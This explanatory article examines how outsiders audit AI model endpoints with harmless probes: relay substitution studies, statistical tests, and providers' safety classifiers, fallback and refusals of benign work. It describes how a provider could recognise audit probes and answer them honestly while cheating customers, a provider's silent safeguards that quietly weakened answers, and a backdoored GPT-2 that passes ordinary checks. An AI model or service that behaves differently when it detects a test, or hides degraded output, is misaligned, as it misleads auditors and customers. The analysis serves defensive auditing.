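# Checking AI models from outside with harmless, ordinary-looking requests

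## What is an external model check, and what must it get right?

An external model check is a test of an AI model by someone who can only send it requests and read its answers. Companies run most of the strongest language models on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so buyers have to judge a model by its answers. A check is usually meant to show whether a service runs the model it advertises. Some checks use harmless requests like those people send every day.

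Suppose a programmer in China wants to use Claude Opus 4.7, an expensive model from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic does not sell to customers in China, so the programmer pays a middleman. Qian (2026), who described this trade for the newsletter ChinaTalk, found prices as low as a tenth of the official one. The programmer's software sends a question to the middleman's server, which forwards it to a model and returns the reply. The reply may come from Opus, but the middleman could also have sent the question to one of Anthropic's cheaper models, or to a Chinese model such as GLM or Qwen, and labeled the reply as Opus. On an easy question, the programmer would see no difference. Asking the model for its name does not help either, because the middleman can plant a false answer in the model's instructions, as Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency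 Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*.

Resellers have a strong incentive to substitute a cheaper model for the one they advertise. Models are priced by the token, which is a word or part of one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists official prices for September 2026 of $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and $0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone may download.

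An *endpoint* is the address to which the programmer's software sends its requests, and the *provider* is whoever operates it. The provider may be the company that made the model or a *relay*, a third party that resells or forwards access to other companies' models (also called a "gateway", "proxy" or "shadow API" in the literature). The *auditor* is the outsider who runs a check, and a *probe* is a request sent to test the endpoint. To judge the answers, the auditor needs a *reference*, a trusted source of the claimed model's answers, such as the maker's own endpoint or a local copy of the model. *Substitution* is serving a different model from the one advertised. In *partial substitution*, the relay does this for only some requests, and the *substitution rate* is the share of requests affected.

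The same model can answer differently depending on how a provider has set it up. For example, providers can change the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, or the *system prompt*, a block of standing instructions placed before the user's message. Legitimate differences of this sort are called *deployment variation*, and a check should ignore them. It is not always clear which differences are legitimate. Miao and colleagues count a copy of the model with coarsely rounded numbers as a substitute, but an honest provider may round a little for speed. An auditor could learn much more from a token's *log-probability*, the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, than from the text alone, but many endpoints do not return log-probabilities.

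### How a test reaches a verdict

Even the genuine model will sometimes answer the same request differently by chance, so a single odd answer doesn't prove that the model isn't genuine. The auditor has to decide how many odd answers are too many.

Suppose the auditor asks the reference 100 short factual questions, records the answers, then asks again and finds that 5% of the genuine model's answers differ from the record. The auditor then asks the relay the same 100 questions, and 12 answers differ. The *null hypothesis* is that the relay is honest. If it is, and each question has an independent 5% chance of a mismatch, 12 or more mismatches should occur in about 0.4% of audits. That figure is the *p-value*. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a *significance level* chosen before the audit, commonly 5%, so this relay fails the check.

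In this example, an endpoint fails the audit if it has ten or more mismatches. An honest endpoint has that many in 2.8% of audits, so 2.8% is the test's *false-positive rate*, the probability that an honest endpoint fails. Failing endpoints at nine mismatches would raise the rate to 6.3%, above the significance level, which is the ceiling the auditor set for it. This ceiling holds only if the test's assumptions are true. If the relay uses a different system prompt and the genuine model then departs from the record 10% of the time, an honest relay will fail about half of its audits.

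A test also has *power*, the probability that it detects a real deviation. Suppose a cheap substitute model departs from the record on 20% of the questions. If the relay sends it every request, the test's power is more than 99%. Power drops to about 82% if the relay sends it half of the requests, and to 38% if it sends a quarter.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that with real answers, detection rates fell more steeply as the share of substituted replies shrank. They mixed stored replies from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with replies from its cheaper relative, GPT-6 Luna, and ran their own test on the mixtures. The test flagged every mixture that was all Luna, 78% of those that were half Luna and 4% of those that were a quarter Luna. A relay's pass therefore means little unless we know what the test would have caught.

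### Four things an outsider may ask

Most of the published evidence addresses the question "Is this the claimed model?", which the example above is also meant to answer.

Auditors can separately check whether an endpoint has changed by comparing it with its own past, and they may not need to know which model it originally ran. Wu and colleagues measured 20 relays and retested 35 of the relay–model pairs 11 to 18 days later, collecting fresh official answers each time in case the official service had also changed. Seven pairs gained or lost a flag. One relay was as accurate as the official GPT-6 Astra in the first round but 25 percentage points behind it in the second. Some of the other shifts were small effects near the threshold, and nobody retested the official endpoint against itself in the same way, so it is hard to say how many of the seven were real changes.

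A customer can also check the bill by multiplying the reported tokens by the listed prices, with a separate rate for input that the provider has stored from earlier requests, and comparing the total with the charge. Lin and colleagues add a local count of the tokens, because the reported count may be wrong. Wu and colleagues found two relays that reported 4,416 input tokens for a question on which the official endpoint reported 36. Across the study, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 extra input tokens for identical requests. At the six services where the balance could be inspected, the charges matched the reported usage to the cent, including the extra tokens at one of them. The extra tokens were unexplained, but a hidden system prompt or inflated counts could account for them.

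Last, an outsider may ask whether the endpoint behaves safely. Testing this usually means sending harmful requests, because a harmless question about the boiling point of a solvent will not show how a model responds to a request for help with fraud. Harmful requests can trigger safety classifiers, which are automated filters that providers use to look for dangerous uses.

### What the shadow-API study found

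Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, searched the code published with academic papers for relays. Among 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences, they found 92 projects that call a language model over the internet. Of these, 21 used at least one shadow API, their term for a relay that sells indirect access in regions the official providers exclude. They then searched GitHub for the shadow APIs' addresses, which led to more code and more addresses, and ended with 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. The operators of 15 of these services had no transparent, verifiable identity.

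They then picked three of the popular services and, between September and December 2025, tested eight models from the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families on each, for a total of 24 endpoints. Their main tool was LLMmap, a program that sends a fixed set of questions, compares the answers with a library of known models, and returns the closest match and its distance. On 11 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the model being sold. On three more, the closest match was the model being sold, but the answers were unusually far from the official model's.

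Some of the 11 look like plain cheating. One service charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini, and its answers most resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is free to download. Others do not fit that explanation. In four cases the match was a model with a higher official price, as when two endpoints sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash answered like the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, another small free model, but scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics contest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can sometimes perform about as well on standard tasks. A simpler explanation is that something other than GLM-4-9B was answering, and that LLMmap, which can only return names from its library, returned the closest one.

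Estimates of LLMmap's false-positive rate differ widely, so it is unclear how many of the 11 failures might be false alarms. Zhang and colleagues measured a rate of 3% on a testbed of three honest and three dishonest endpoints. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one failure on average. But Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *KBF* that LLMmap wrongly flagged 5 of 16 honest endpoints, and 19 of 30 honest trials when they varied system prompts, temperature and similar settings. At a rate of 5 in 16, 24 honest endpoints would produce seven or eight failures on average. Neither rate can be applied directly to the shadow APIs, because Zhang and colleagues' testbed was tiny and Fang and colleagues were measuring a competitor to their own method.

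Zhang and colleagues also ran Model Equality Testing, which checks whether two batches of answers could come from the same source. It rejected each of the 11 endpoints on at least one set of questions, which offers some corroboration. This support is weaker than it seems, because Model Equality Testing also flagged 29 of the 30 honest trials under Fang and colleagues' varied settings. Both of the tests Zhang and colleagues ran react to a changed system prompt, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

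A failed check shows that the endpoint's answers differ from the reference's, but not why. Instructions alone can change a model's score. In an early pilot by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus scored 6 out of 40 with an explicit instruction about refusing and 20 out of 40 without it. A relay that adds its own instructions to the genuine model could therefore fail a test without substituting another model.

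A match also doesn't prove that an endpoint behaves like the official one. All three services passed the LLMmap check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet they answered only about 37% of a set of medical examination questions correctly, against 84% for the official endpoint. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the services ran the real model but cut back its step-by-step reasoning to save money. Safety results also differed, in both directions. Under one method of disguising harmful requests, answers from the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while those from the three services scored about 0.67. For GPT-5-mini under another method, one service scored 0.04 against the official endpoint's 0.02. Safety results obtained through a relay may therefore not hold for the official model.

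The 45.83% figure covers only three services, chosen for their popularity, over four months in a market where relays change suppliers without notice, so it is not an estimate of how many relays cheat. Even on a sceptical reading, though, customers of these services had little reason to trust the label.

### Four requirements and how they conflict

Fang and colleagues set four requirements for a useful check. It should be accurate, which means detecting substitutions that matter economically and rarely accusing an honest relay, since a false accusation does real damage. It should be robust to differences in how a model is deployed. Its probes should be benign and renewable, because a relay that recognises a probe can block it or forward just that request to the genuine model. A *benign probe* has harmless content and could plausibly come from an ordinary user, and a *renewable probe* is one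 that the auditor can easily replace with a fresh one of the same kind. Finally, the check must be cheap enough to repeat. Fang and colleagues compare six methods and find that only their own, which uses questions about obscure facts at the edge of the claimed model's knowledge, meets all four requirements. The scoring may deserve a little less weight because they were rating their own method, but the requirements are still useful.

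Accuracy and robustness conflict most directly. The null hypothesis in Miao and colleagues' test is that relay and reference have exactly the same distribution of answers. An added system prompt can make that false even when the model is genuine, and Miao and colleagues found that their test rejected some genuine models when settings changed. Collecting more answers makes this worse because it raises the power to detect every difference, including those not caused by substitution. Model Equality Testing caught all 60 substitutions in Fang and colleagues' comparison, but a test that flags nearly everything, including genuine models, would also do so. The remedy is to add a margin, so that the test rejects only when mismatches exceed what the genuine model shows under ordinary variation. The margin reduces the test's power, first against close relatives of the claimed model and low substitution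 rates.

Collecting more answers makes a check more accurate but also more expensive. When Miao and colleagues collected ten answers to each of their five probes, the verdict was right about 91% of the time for the model GLM-5.3. With fifty answers to each, it was right more than 99.5% of the time.

The requirement that probes be renewable is the awkward one, because it conflicts with the other three. Miao and colleagues' probes ask the model to pick from a short list of, say, numbers or colours. An audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048, largely because the auditor pays once to record the reference's answers and then reuses them. But each audit sends the same five prompts fifty times each, a pattern that few customers would produce and that a watchful relay operator could learn to spot. Fresh probes avoid this, but the auditor must first send each new set to the reference to learn how steady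 the genuine model's answers are and whether a cheaper model would give the same ones. Many ordinary questions fail that screening. Asking for the capital of France, for example, gets the same reply from every model on the market.

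## How do providers block, limit or reroute security-sensitive requests?

Providers use automated filters to check for signs of misuse before a request reaches a strong language model and while the model is answering. A flagged request may return a refusal, an error or an answer from a weaker model, and a sender with enough flagged requests can lose access. This complicates external checks because an answer from a weaker model can come from an honest provider's filtering as well as from a cheating relay.

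### What triggers a filter

These filters, known as safety classifiers, are often smaller AI models that run alongside the main one. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5 (released in June 2026), Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and Opus 5 and 5.5.

Anthropic tries to block only some requests related to computer security. After relaunching Fable 5 in July 2026, it published a list of what its classifiers should stop. The list includes plainly criminal work, such as writing ransomware. It also includes penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weaknesses), because security professionals do this every day but it looks much the same when a criminal does it. The classifiers should allow debugging, configuring a firewall and studying for a certificate. For activities in between, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, Anthropic expects to allow many requests but still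 blocks a large fraction.

The classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Something other than the sender's own words may trigger a block. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. If a relay adds its own instructions, the classifier presumably checks those too, and it could flag a harmless probe because of text the auditor never saw.

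### Refusal and fallback at Anthropic

*Fallback* means answering a flagged request with a less capable model. Whether it happens depends on the request's subject and the model. The table combines the rules for Fable with those in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and the billing rules in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, as they stood in November 2026.

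| Subject of the flagged request | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Charge for a refusal before any output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | No |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology or toxicology | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback | Yes |
| Development of frontier language models | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback | Yes |
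| Extraction of the model's reasoning | Blocked outright | Blocked outright | Blocked outright | Yes |

These rules change often. At the launch in June, Anthropic sent flagged biology questions and suspected *distillation* (the use of Claude's answers to train a competing model) to Opus 4.8. By November it was blocking, without offering another model, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, which it treats as a form of distillation.

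People who use Anthropic's apps get fallback automatically. They see a notice that the model has switched and a label on the answer, and the conversation stays on the older model until they switch back. Software that calls the model directly gets no fallback unless its developer has asked for it. Without fallback, the software receives a refusal with the status code 200, which normally means success. The refusal has a stop reason of "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". If the classifier acted before the model produced any output, the refusal contains no text, and a program that checks only for error codes will record a successful request with an empty answer.

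A developer who has switched on fallback gets an answer from an older fallback model within the same request. The response names the model that answered and marks the handover. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model. Those answers still name the model but don't mark the handover. An auditor who puts many probes into one conversation could trip the classifier once and then get the fallback model's answers to later probes.

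Anthropic does not charge for a request that it refuses on cybersecurity grounds before any output, but it does charge in the other three categories in the table. It says it charges because this hinders large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and because it had measured few false positives in those categories as of September 2026. At Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused biology question of 400 tokens costs only 0.4 cents. If a second model then answers, the sender pays that model's price for the answer, and Anthropic credits the extra cost of loading the conversation into it.

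A classifier can also interrupt an answer partway through. The sender pays for the input and the text produced so far. Without fallback, the sender should discard that text as incomplete. With fallback, if the text arrives piece by piece, the fallback model continues from where the first model stopped, but the label at the start of the answer names only the first model. If the whole answer arrives at once, the fallback model starts again from the beginning and the sender never sees the unfinished text.

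*Rate limits* cap how much a customer may send in a given period. A refused request counts toward the limit even when the customer isn't charged for it. With fallback, each attempt counts toward the limit of the model that ran it. If the fallback model has reached its limit or is overloaded, the sender gets the original refusal, so a probe that is answered when traffic is low may be refused when it is high.

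Providers may also treat the same request differently depending on which customer sends it. To block fewer legitimate requests, Anthropic is "factoring in a range of account trust signals", which it does not list. Customers in its vetted-access programmes face even fewer restrictions. A probe that passes when sent from the auditor's own account may therefore trigger a classifier when sent from the relay's account.

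### Errors and suspended access at OpenAI

OpenAI also used classifiers in its coding tool Codex to reroute high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking, according to its *Cyber Safety* as of May 2026. The restriction could apply to a whole account, and affected users could regain the stronger model by verifying their identity. OpenAI planned to judge individual requests instead in most cases. Users could see which model had answered in the request logs. OpenAI first added a notice of rerouting to a test version of the command-line program and promised it for the other versions within days, so some users may have had to check the logs to learn that they had been rerouted.

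OpenAI applies different rules to software that calls its models directly. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, as of November 2026, the extra safeguards apply to models that the company rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. A single odd request usually has no visible effect, but if suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI withdraws access to the models for seven days unless the customer successfully appeals. Requests made during that time return an error with the code "cyber_policy". Customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, under which OpenAI does not store their requests, can also get this error for a single flagged request, sometimes in the middle of an answer. *Cybersecurity checks* does not state whether OpenAI charges for requests that end this way.

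A business can attach a *safety identifier* to its requests, a code that shows which of its users sent them. If it does, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, OpenAI may suspend the whole organization. If a relay forwards thousands of customers' requests through one account without identifiers, one auditor's probes could therefore make all of them lose access to a model. This would harm an honest business, and the auditor might then record the resulting errors as evidence against it.

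Providers can also flag a conversation for review after the model has answered normally. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess the safety of a conversation after each response and give it a priority score for human review. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful. A batch of security-themed probes might therefore get ordinary answers and still bring the account to a reviewer's attention.

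### When the provider does not tell the sender

The interventions described so far are disclosed, meaning a notice, label or error shows that a filter has acted. Fable 5 launched with a silent intervention, which changes the answer without any such sign.

The system card, the document in which Anthropic reports a model's tests and safeguards, originally described measures against requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as designing chips for AI. Willison (2026) preserved the passage. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but less effectively, and would not fall back to another model. The methods included changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity with "steering vectors", and adding a small set of specially trained weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic,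 concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Anthropic said it worried that Fable would speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. That explains why it limited the model, but not why it did so secretly. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) suggests that Anthropic may have hidden the limits because a visible block shows attackers which of their attempts have failed. The essay also points out, though, that the same argument would apply to hacking and biology, where mistakes could be more dangerous and Anthropic still told users about each fallback.

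Critics quickly objected that users could not tell when the policy affected them. Ready (2026), a developer who trains small models for a travel app, wrote in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that after a bad answer, a developer could not know whether the model had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden policy had taken effect. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* adds that users cannot report false alarms they cannot see, so Anthropic would lose the complaints that had helped it correct earlier classifiers. AI safety researchers hesitated to use Fable because they could not tell whether the policy covered their work.

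Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. It told WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff", as The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reported. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) records, in a change note dated June 11, that a visible fallback to an Opus model had replaced the hidden measures. A later passage confirms that the original version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". As of November, software that sends such a request receives either a refusal with its own category or, if fallback is on, a labelled answer from Opus 5.

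An outside check made of ordinary questions would almost certainly have missed the hidden policy. The affected 0.03% of requests were concentrated among those about building language models, which a set of everyday questions would not contain. Even if they had been scattered at random, an audit of 100 requests would have had only a 3% chance of including one. The public learned of the policy because Anthropic described it in the system card.

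### How often harmless requests get caught

*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its release and was downgraded to Opus 4.8. The same question got a normal answer soon afterwards. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* was also switched to another model after asking Fable to check and fix the mathematics in a published machine learning paper. The work was good, and the reader would not have noticed the switch without the notice.

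At launch, Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions involved any fallback, but the rate varies widely by subject. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of practical programming tasks, 20.9% of the trials hit a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. Fable scored 84.3%, while the same model without those safeguards scored 88.0%. The effect was larger on science questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 93.18%, but it fell to 55.56% if refusals counted as failures, which would have moved the model from second place to 94th in the ranking. Both benchmarks test legitimate skills, and scores in these subjects can depend as much on the classifier as on the model.

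Anthropic has both tightened and loosened Fable 5's filters since June. The US government imposed export controls on the model on June 12, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew it until July 1. The model returned with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In August the company loosened the biology filter, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its testing.

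Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs* cites Anthropic as saying that sessions in its programming tool, Claude Code, had on average 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions than under the previous Fable 5 safeguards. That count includes justified interventions, so it doesn't show how far false positives fell. Some of the fall may also reflect a rule change. According to the Fable 5.1 edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model may now look for vulnerabilities in source code for any customer. Anthropic reports fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, but the safeguards remained more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic still warns on its help page that users who bring cybersecurity tasks to Fable "should expect high fallback rates".

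Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic argues that missing a dangerous request is worse than annoying a customer with a false alarm, because the missed request could contribute to a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. The company says it blocked almost all biology requests at first because building a precise filter beforehand would have delayed the release by weeks or months. OpenAI also says that it is still calibrating its cybersecurity checks and that they may occasionally flag legitimate research.

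An auditor can't assume that a question that passed last month will pass today. The protein question went to two different models within days, although the service's name had not changed. A check that compares an endpoint with its own past would have detected a real difference in the answers but not shown that a filter caused it.

### How fallback can lead to a false accusation

In the earlier example of an audit with 100 factual questions, the genuine model departed from its recorded answers 5% of the time, and an endpoint failed if it had ten or more mismatches. Now suppose a relay sells access to Fable 5.2, and 20 of the 100 questions are about well-known past software vulnerabilities. Anthropic lists questions about historical vulnerabilities among benign uses. The auditor records reference answers from Anthropic's own endpoint, where Fable answers every question. A week later, Anthropic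 tightens its classifier, and the auditor then tests the relay.

The relay is honest and forwards every question to Fable unchanged. The classifier now flags the 20 questions about vulnerabilities. The relay has switched on fallback so that its customers always get an answer, and Opus 4.8 answers those 20. The relay could also resend refused requests itself, as AWS documents for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic's response to the relay names Opus 4.8, but the relay's software passes only the text on to customers.

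If Opus 4.8 differs from the recorded answers on 20% of questions, as the cheap substitute did in the earlier example, this honest relay will fail about 27% of audits. Without the flagged questions, it would fail 2.8%. A relay that had not switched on fallback would return 20 empty answers, and it would fail every audit if the auditor counted these as mismatches.

Looking more closely could make the auditor more confident in the wrong verdict. The 20 answers do come from an older model, and a good test might identify it as Opus 4.8. The results would look the same as partial substitution at a rate of 20%, so the auditor would be wrong about who made the switch despite having identified the model correctly.

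The relay could forward Anthropic's label, but the auditor would still have to trust the relay to report it truthfully. A cheating relay could send every request to Opus 4.8 and attach a false fallback notice to each answer. The auditor could repeat the disputed questions at Anthropic's own endpoint on the same day to see whether the classifier flags them there. Even then, the two accounts might have different trust signals, or the relay might have added instructions that set off the filter.

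It is easier to leave sensitive subjects such as hacking, biology, chemistry and the development of language models out of the probes, even when the question itself is harmless. Auditors should also avoid asking a model to write out its reasoning in a separate field before it answers, because Anthropic lists this as a common cause of refusals for reasoning extraction. A classifier should intervene so rarely on questions about cooking or railway timetables that fallback is unlikely to explain an answer from the wrong model.

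## How can answers change once a test is recognised?

A safety classifier reacts to what a request is about. A dishonest provider could instead look for signs that a request comes from an auditor, answer it with the genuine model, and give ordinary customers a cheaper one. The provider would then pass the audit while cheating its customers.

Two other problems can look similar from outside. A provider may send a random share of requests to a cheaper model without trying to recognise probes, and a check may then include too few substituted answers for the tester to notice. The model itself may also detect a test and change its behaviour, even when the provider is honest.

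### How a provider can choose which model answers

Suppose a request x reaches a provider, which sends it to a substitute with probability q(x) and to the claimed model otherwise. The probability that the customer receives a particular answer y is then

P(y | x) = (1 − q(x)) · P_claimed(y | x) + q(x) · P_substitute(y | x)

where P_claimed and P_substitute are the probabilities that each model would give that answer. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, use this kind of mixture to describe random substitution, with the same probability for every request. They add that a sophisticated provider might substitute less often when the pattern of requests suggests an audit. The probability can therefore depend on earlier requests as well as on x.

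An honest provider has q(x) = 0 for every request. A provider that substitutes at random has a constant q, such as 0.2. A provider that recognises probes has q(x) = 0 for requests that look like probes and q(x) near 1 for the rest.

Customers care about the average of q over their own requests, but an auditor learns only its average over the probes. Under random substitution the two averages are the same, so enough probes will reveal the cheating. If the provider recognises every probe and sends it to the genuine model, the answers have the same distribution as an honest provider's, and more probes of the same kind will not reveal the cheating. In the earlier audit with 100 questions, a relay that recognised all of them would fail no more often than an honest one, even if no customer reached the genuine model.

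Recognising probes is also more profitable than substituting at random. At the official prices that Miao and colleagues list, a relay that sells Claude Opus 5.5 but sends a random fifth of its requests to GPT-OSS-120B would cut its spending on output tokens by about 20%. If it could recognise the occasional probe and sent everything else to GPT-OSS-120B, it would save about 99%.

The relay doesn't need to identify probes precisely, either. If it mistakes a customer for an auditor, that customer just gets the model they paid for. A relay that wrongly treats 5% of ordinary requests as probes still keeps about 95% of its savings, so it can flag requests on weak evidence.

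### Why public questions and repeated prompts are exposed

Fixed public questions, such as those in benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for comparing models), are the easiest probes to recognise because the provider can download them too. In an attack that Cai and colleagues call *benchmark evasion*, the provider compares each incoming request with a list of known test questions. Exact matching catches copies, and comparing meanings can catch questions that the auditor has only reworded. When the provider finds a match, it returns an answer from the genuine model, either newly generated or stored in advance. It can supply the genuine model's log-probabilities in the same way, so asking for them would not expose the trick. Questions such as "What model are you?" have the same weakness.

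Repeating a prompt can reveal an audit even if the prompt isn't public. Methods that compare distributions of answers need many answers to the same prompt, and Cai and colleagues list repeated prompts among the patterns that might suggest an audit. Some ordinary software also repeats text, for example by sending the same instructions with each new document, but Miao and colleagues' audit repeats whole prompts word for word.

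*Prompt caching* can make this repetition easier to see. Many providers store the work of processing the beginning of a prompt and reuse it, at a lower price, when another request starts with the same text. Their software therefore already matches new requests against recent ones. The model still writes a new answer each time, so prompt caching alone does not hide a substitution. It also usually applies only to long prompts, so a short factual question would rarely trigger it.

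Endpoints often report how many input tokens came from the cache, which can also give the auditor a clue. If a relay reports thousands of cached tokens for a short question that the auditor has just written, the relay is probably adding a long system prompt of its own. Such a prompt is one possible source of the extra tokens that Wu and colleagues found.

A word-for-word repeat of a long paragraph suggests that the endpoint has replayed a stored answer, because a model at a normal temperature rarely writes the same long paragraph twice. This doesn't prove cheating, since an honest provider might reuse answers to save money. A dishonest provider could also avoid such repeats by storing several answers to each question.

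### What Cai and colleagues measured

Cai and colleagues experimented with random substitution and *quantisation*, which means rounding a model's numbers so that it needs less memory and often runs faster. A provider can sell the quantised copy as the original.

The researchers first trained classifiers to guess whether a text came from the original model or a quantised copy. They used four models, two quantised versions of each, and four kinds of classifier, with 10,000 training texts per version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.65%, where guessing would give 50%. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier was right about 98% of the time when telling unrelated models apart, and about 80% of the time for larger and smaller models from the same series.

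Asking the models to identify themselves didn't work either. Cai and colleagues put identity questions to original and quantised models 500 times each. The models gave at most their family name and developer, which a quantised copy shares with the original. When asked directly about their size or quantisation, they were right less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling three of the models that they were Meta's LLaMA made their answers much less accurate, although they sometimes still revealed their real identity, as in the reply "I am an AI model trained by Mistral AI, not Meta AI".

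The third method was Model Equality Testing, which Zhang and colleagues also used on relays. In the version Cai and colleagues ran, the similarity of two answers is the number of positions where they have the same token. The test adds the average similarity among the relay's answers to the average among the reference's answers, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups. If both groups come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. To see how large a result chance could produce, the auditor shuffles the answers between the groups 1,000 times and recalculates the result each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the real one.

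Cai and colleagues used 25 passages from Wikipedia in several languages as prompts, and limited each answer to 50 tokens. They simulated 100 audits for each comparison, at a significance level of 5%. For three small models, the test caught a quantised copy in fewer than 20% of audits, even when the copy answered every request. The rate was usually about 5%, which is how often the test would flag an honest provider. The test did better on two larger models, each with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), so they used those for the experiment on random substitution, which mixed answers from the original model and its quantised copy. When 20% of the answers came from the copy, the share of audits in which the test caught the substitution fell to about 5%.

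Power falls this steeply partly because the test measures a squared distance. If the substitute answers a share q of requests, the difference between the relay's distribution and the genuine one is proportional to q, so the squared distance is proportional to q². At a substitution rate of 20%, the signal is 4% as strong as under full substitution.

A quantised copy is one of the hardest substitutes to detect, but it keeps much of the original's ability, so missing one may harm customers less than missing a much weaker model. An unrelated model should be easier to detect. But a different model can also go undetected if it answers only a small share of requests, as Wu and colleagues' mixtures of GPT-6 Astra and Luna replies showed.

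Cai and colleagues described benchmark evasion but did not test it. A later version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls software-only checks "fundamentally unreliable" and recommends hardware that can prove which model ran. That verdict fits quantised copies and providers that swap the model on only a small share of requests. It seems too harsh for a relay that sends every request to an unrelated model, because text classifiers can identify that model well if the relay does not recognise the probes. But a provider can also train a cheaper model to pass some identity tests.

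### A responder that switches models

*Trust from afar*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, tested a responder that switches models. The paper used versions of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and measured how many queries an auditor would need to tell an altered version from a trusted reference. The auditor sends prompts called challenges and checks the responses against the reference.

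The switching responder evaded detection by challenges made of repeated tokens, but a single mixed challenge exposed it. Its routing function had q(x) = 0 for the inputs it recognised, so more challenges of that kind would not have helped, whereas the mixed challenge went beyond those inputs. Across the whole benchmark, detection depended more on the choice of challenges than on how the model had been altered.

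This is good evidence for varying the probes, but a commercial relay may be harder to expose than the responder in the experiment. It could also check an account's age or how many requests arrive at once, which an auditor can't hide by choosing different questions. *Trust from afar* concludes that no statistical test on its own can rule out switching during an audit, and proposes adding a cryptographic proof that ties each response to a particular model.

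The paper also includes a version of GPT-2 with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. This version passed every ordinary set of challenges, but a single query exposed it when the auditor designed the probes with the trigger in mind. Customers who never type the trigger may get the service they expect, in which case a pass on everyday questions fairly describes that service. The same pass would badly mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether the model was safe.

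### Have real providers done this to auditors?

The evidence that providers could recognise audits is much stronger than the evidence that any provider has done so. Cai and colleagues present benchmark evasion as a threat but do not report a real case. Anthropic's short-lived silent safeguards for Fable 5 show that a provider can identify a class of requests and quietly weaken the answers, but Anthropic aimed them at people developing language models, not auditors.

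Results from working relays suggest that at least some did not recognise a well-known test. Any relay operator could look up LLMmap's fixed questions, and a relay that recognised them and forwarded them to the genuine model should have passed. Yet 11 of the 24 endpoints that Zhang and colleagues tested failed, and these must have belonged to at least two of the three services. Some of the failures may have been false alarms, but one service sold Qwen-like answers as GPT-4o-mini, which is hard to explain if it was recognising the questions.

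The Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints that passed LLMmap but did badly on medical questions look more like benchmark evasion, since a relay that recognised only the LLMmap questions would show this pattern. But Zhang and colleagues' explanation, reduced reasoning, seems more likely, because it is hard to see why a service would recognise LLMmap's questions for one model but not for others.

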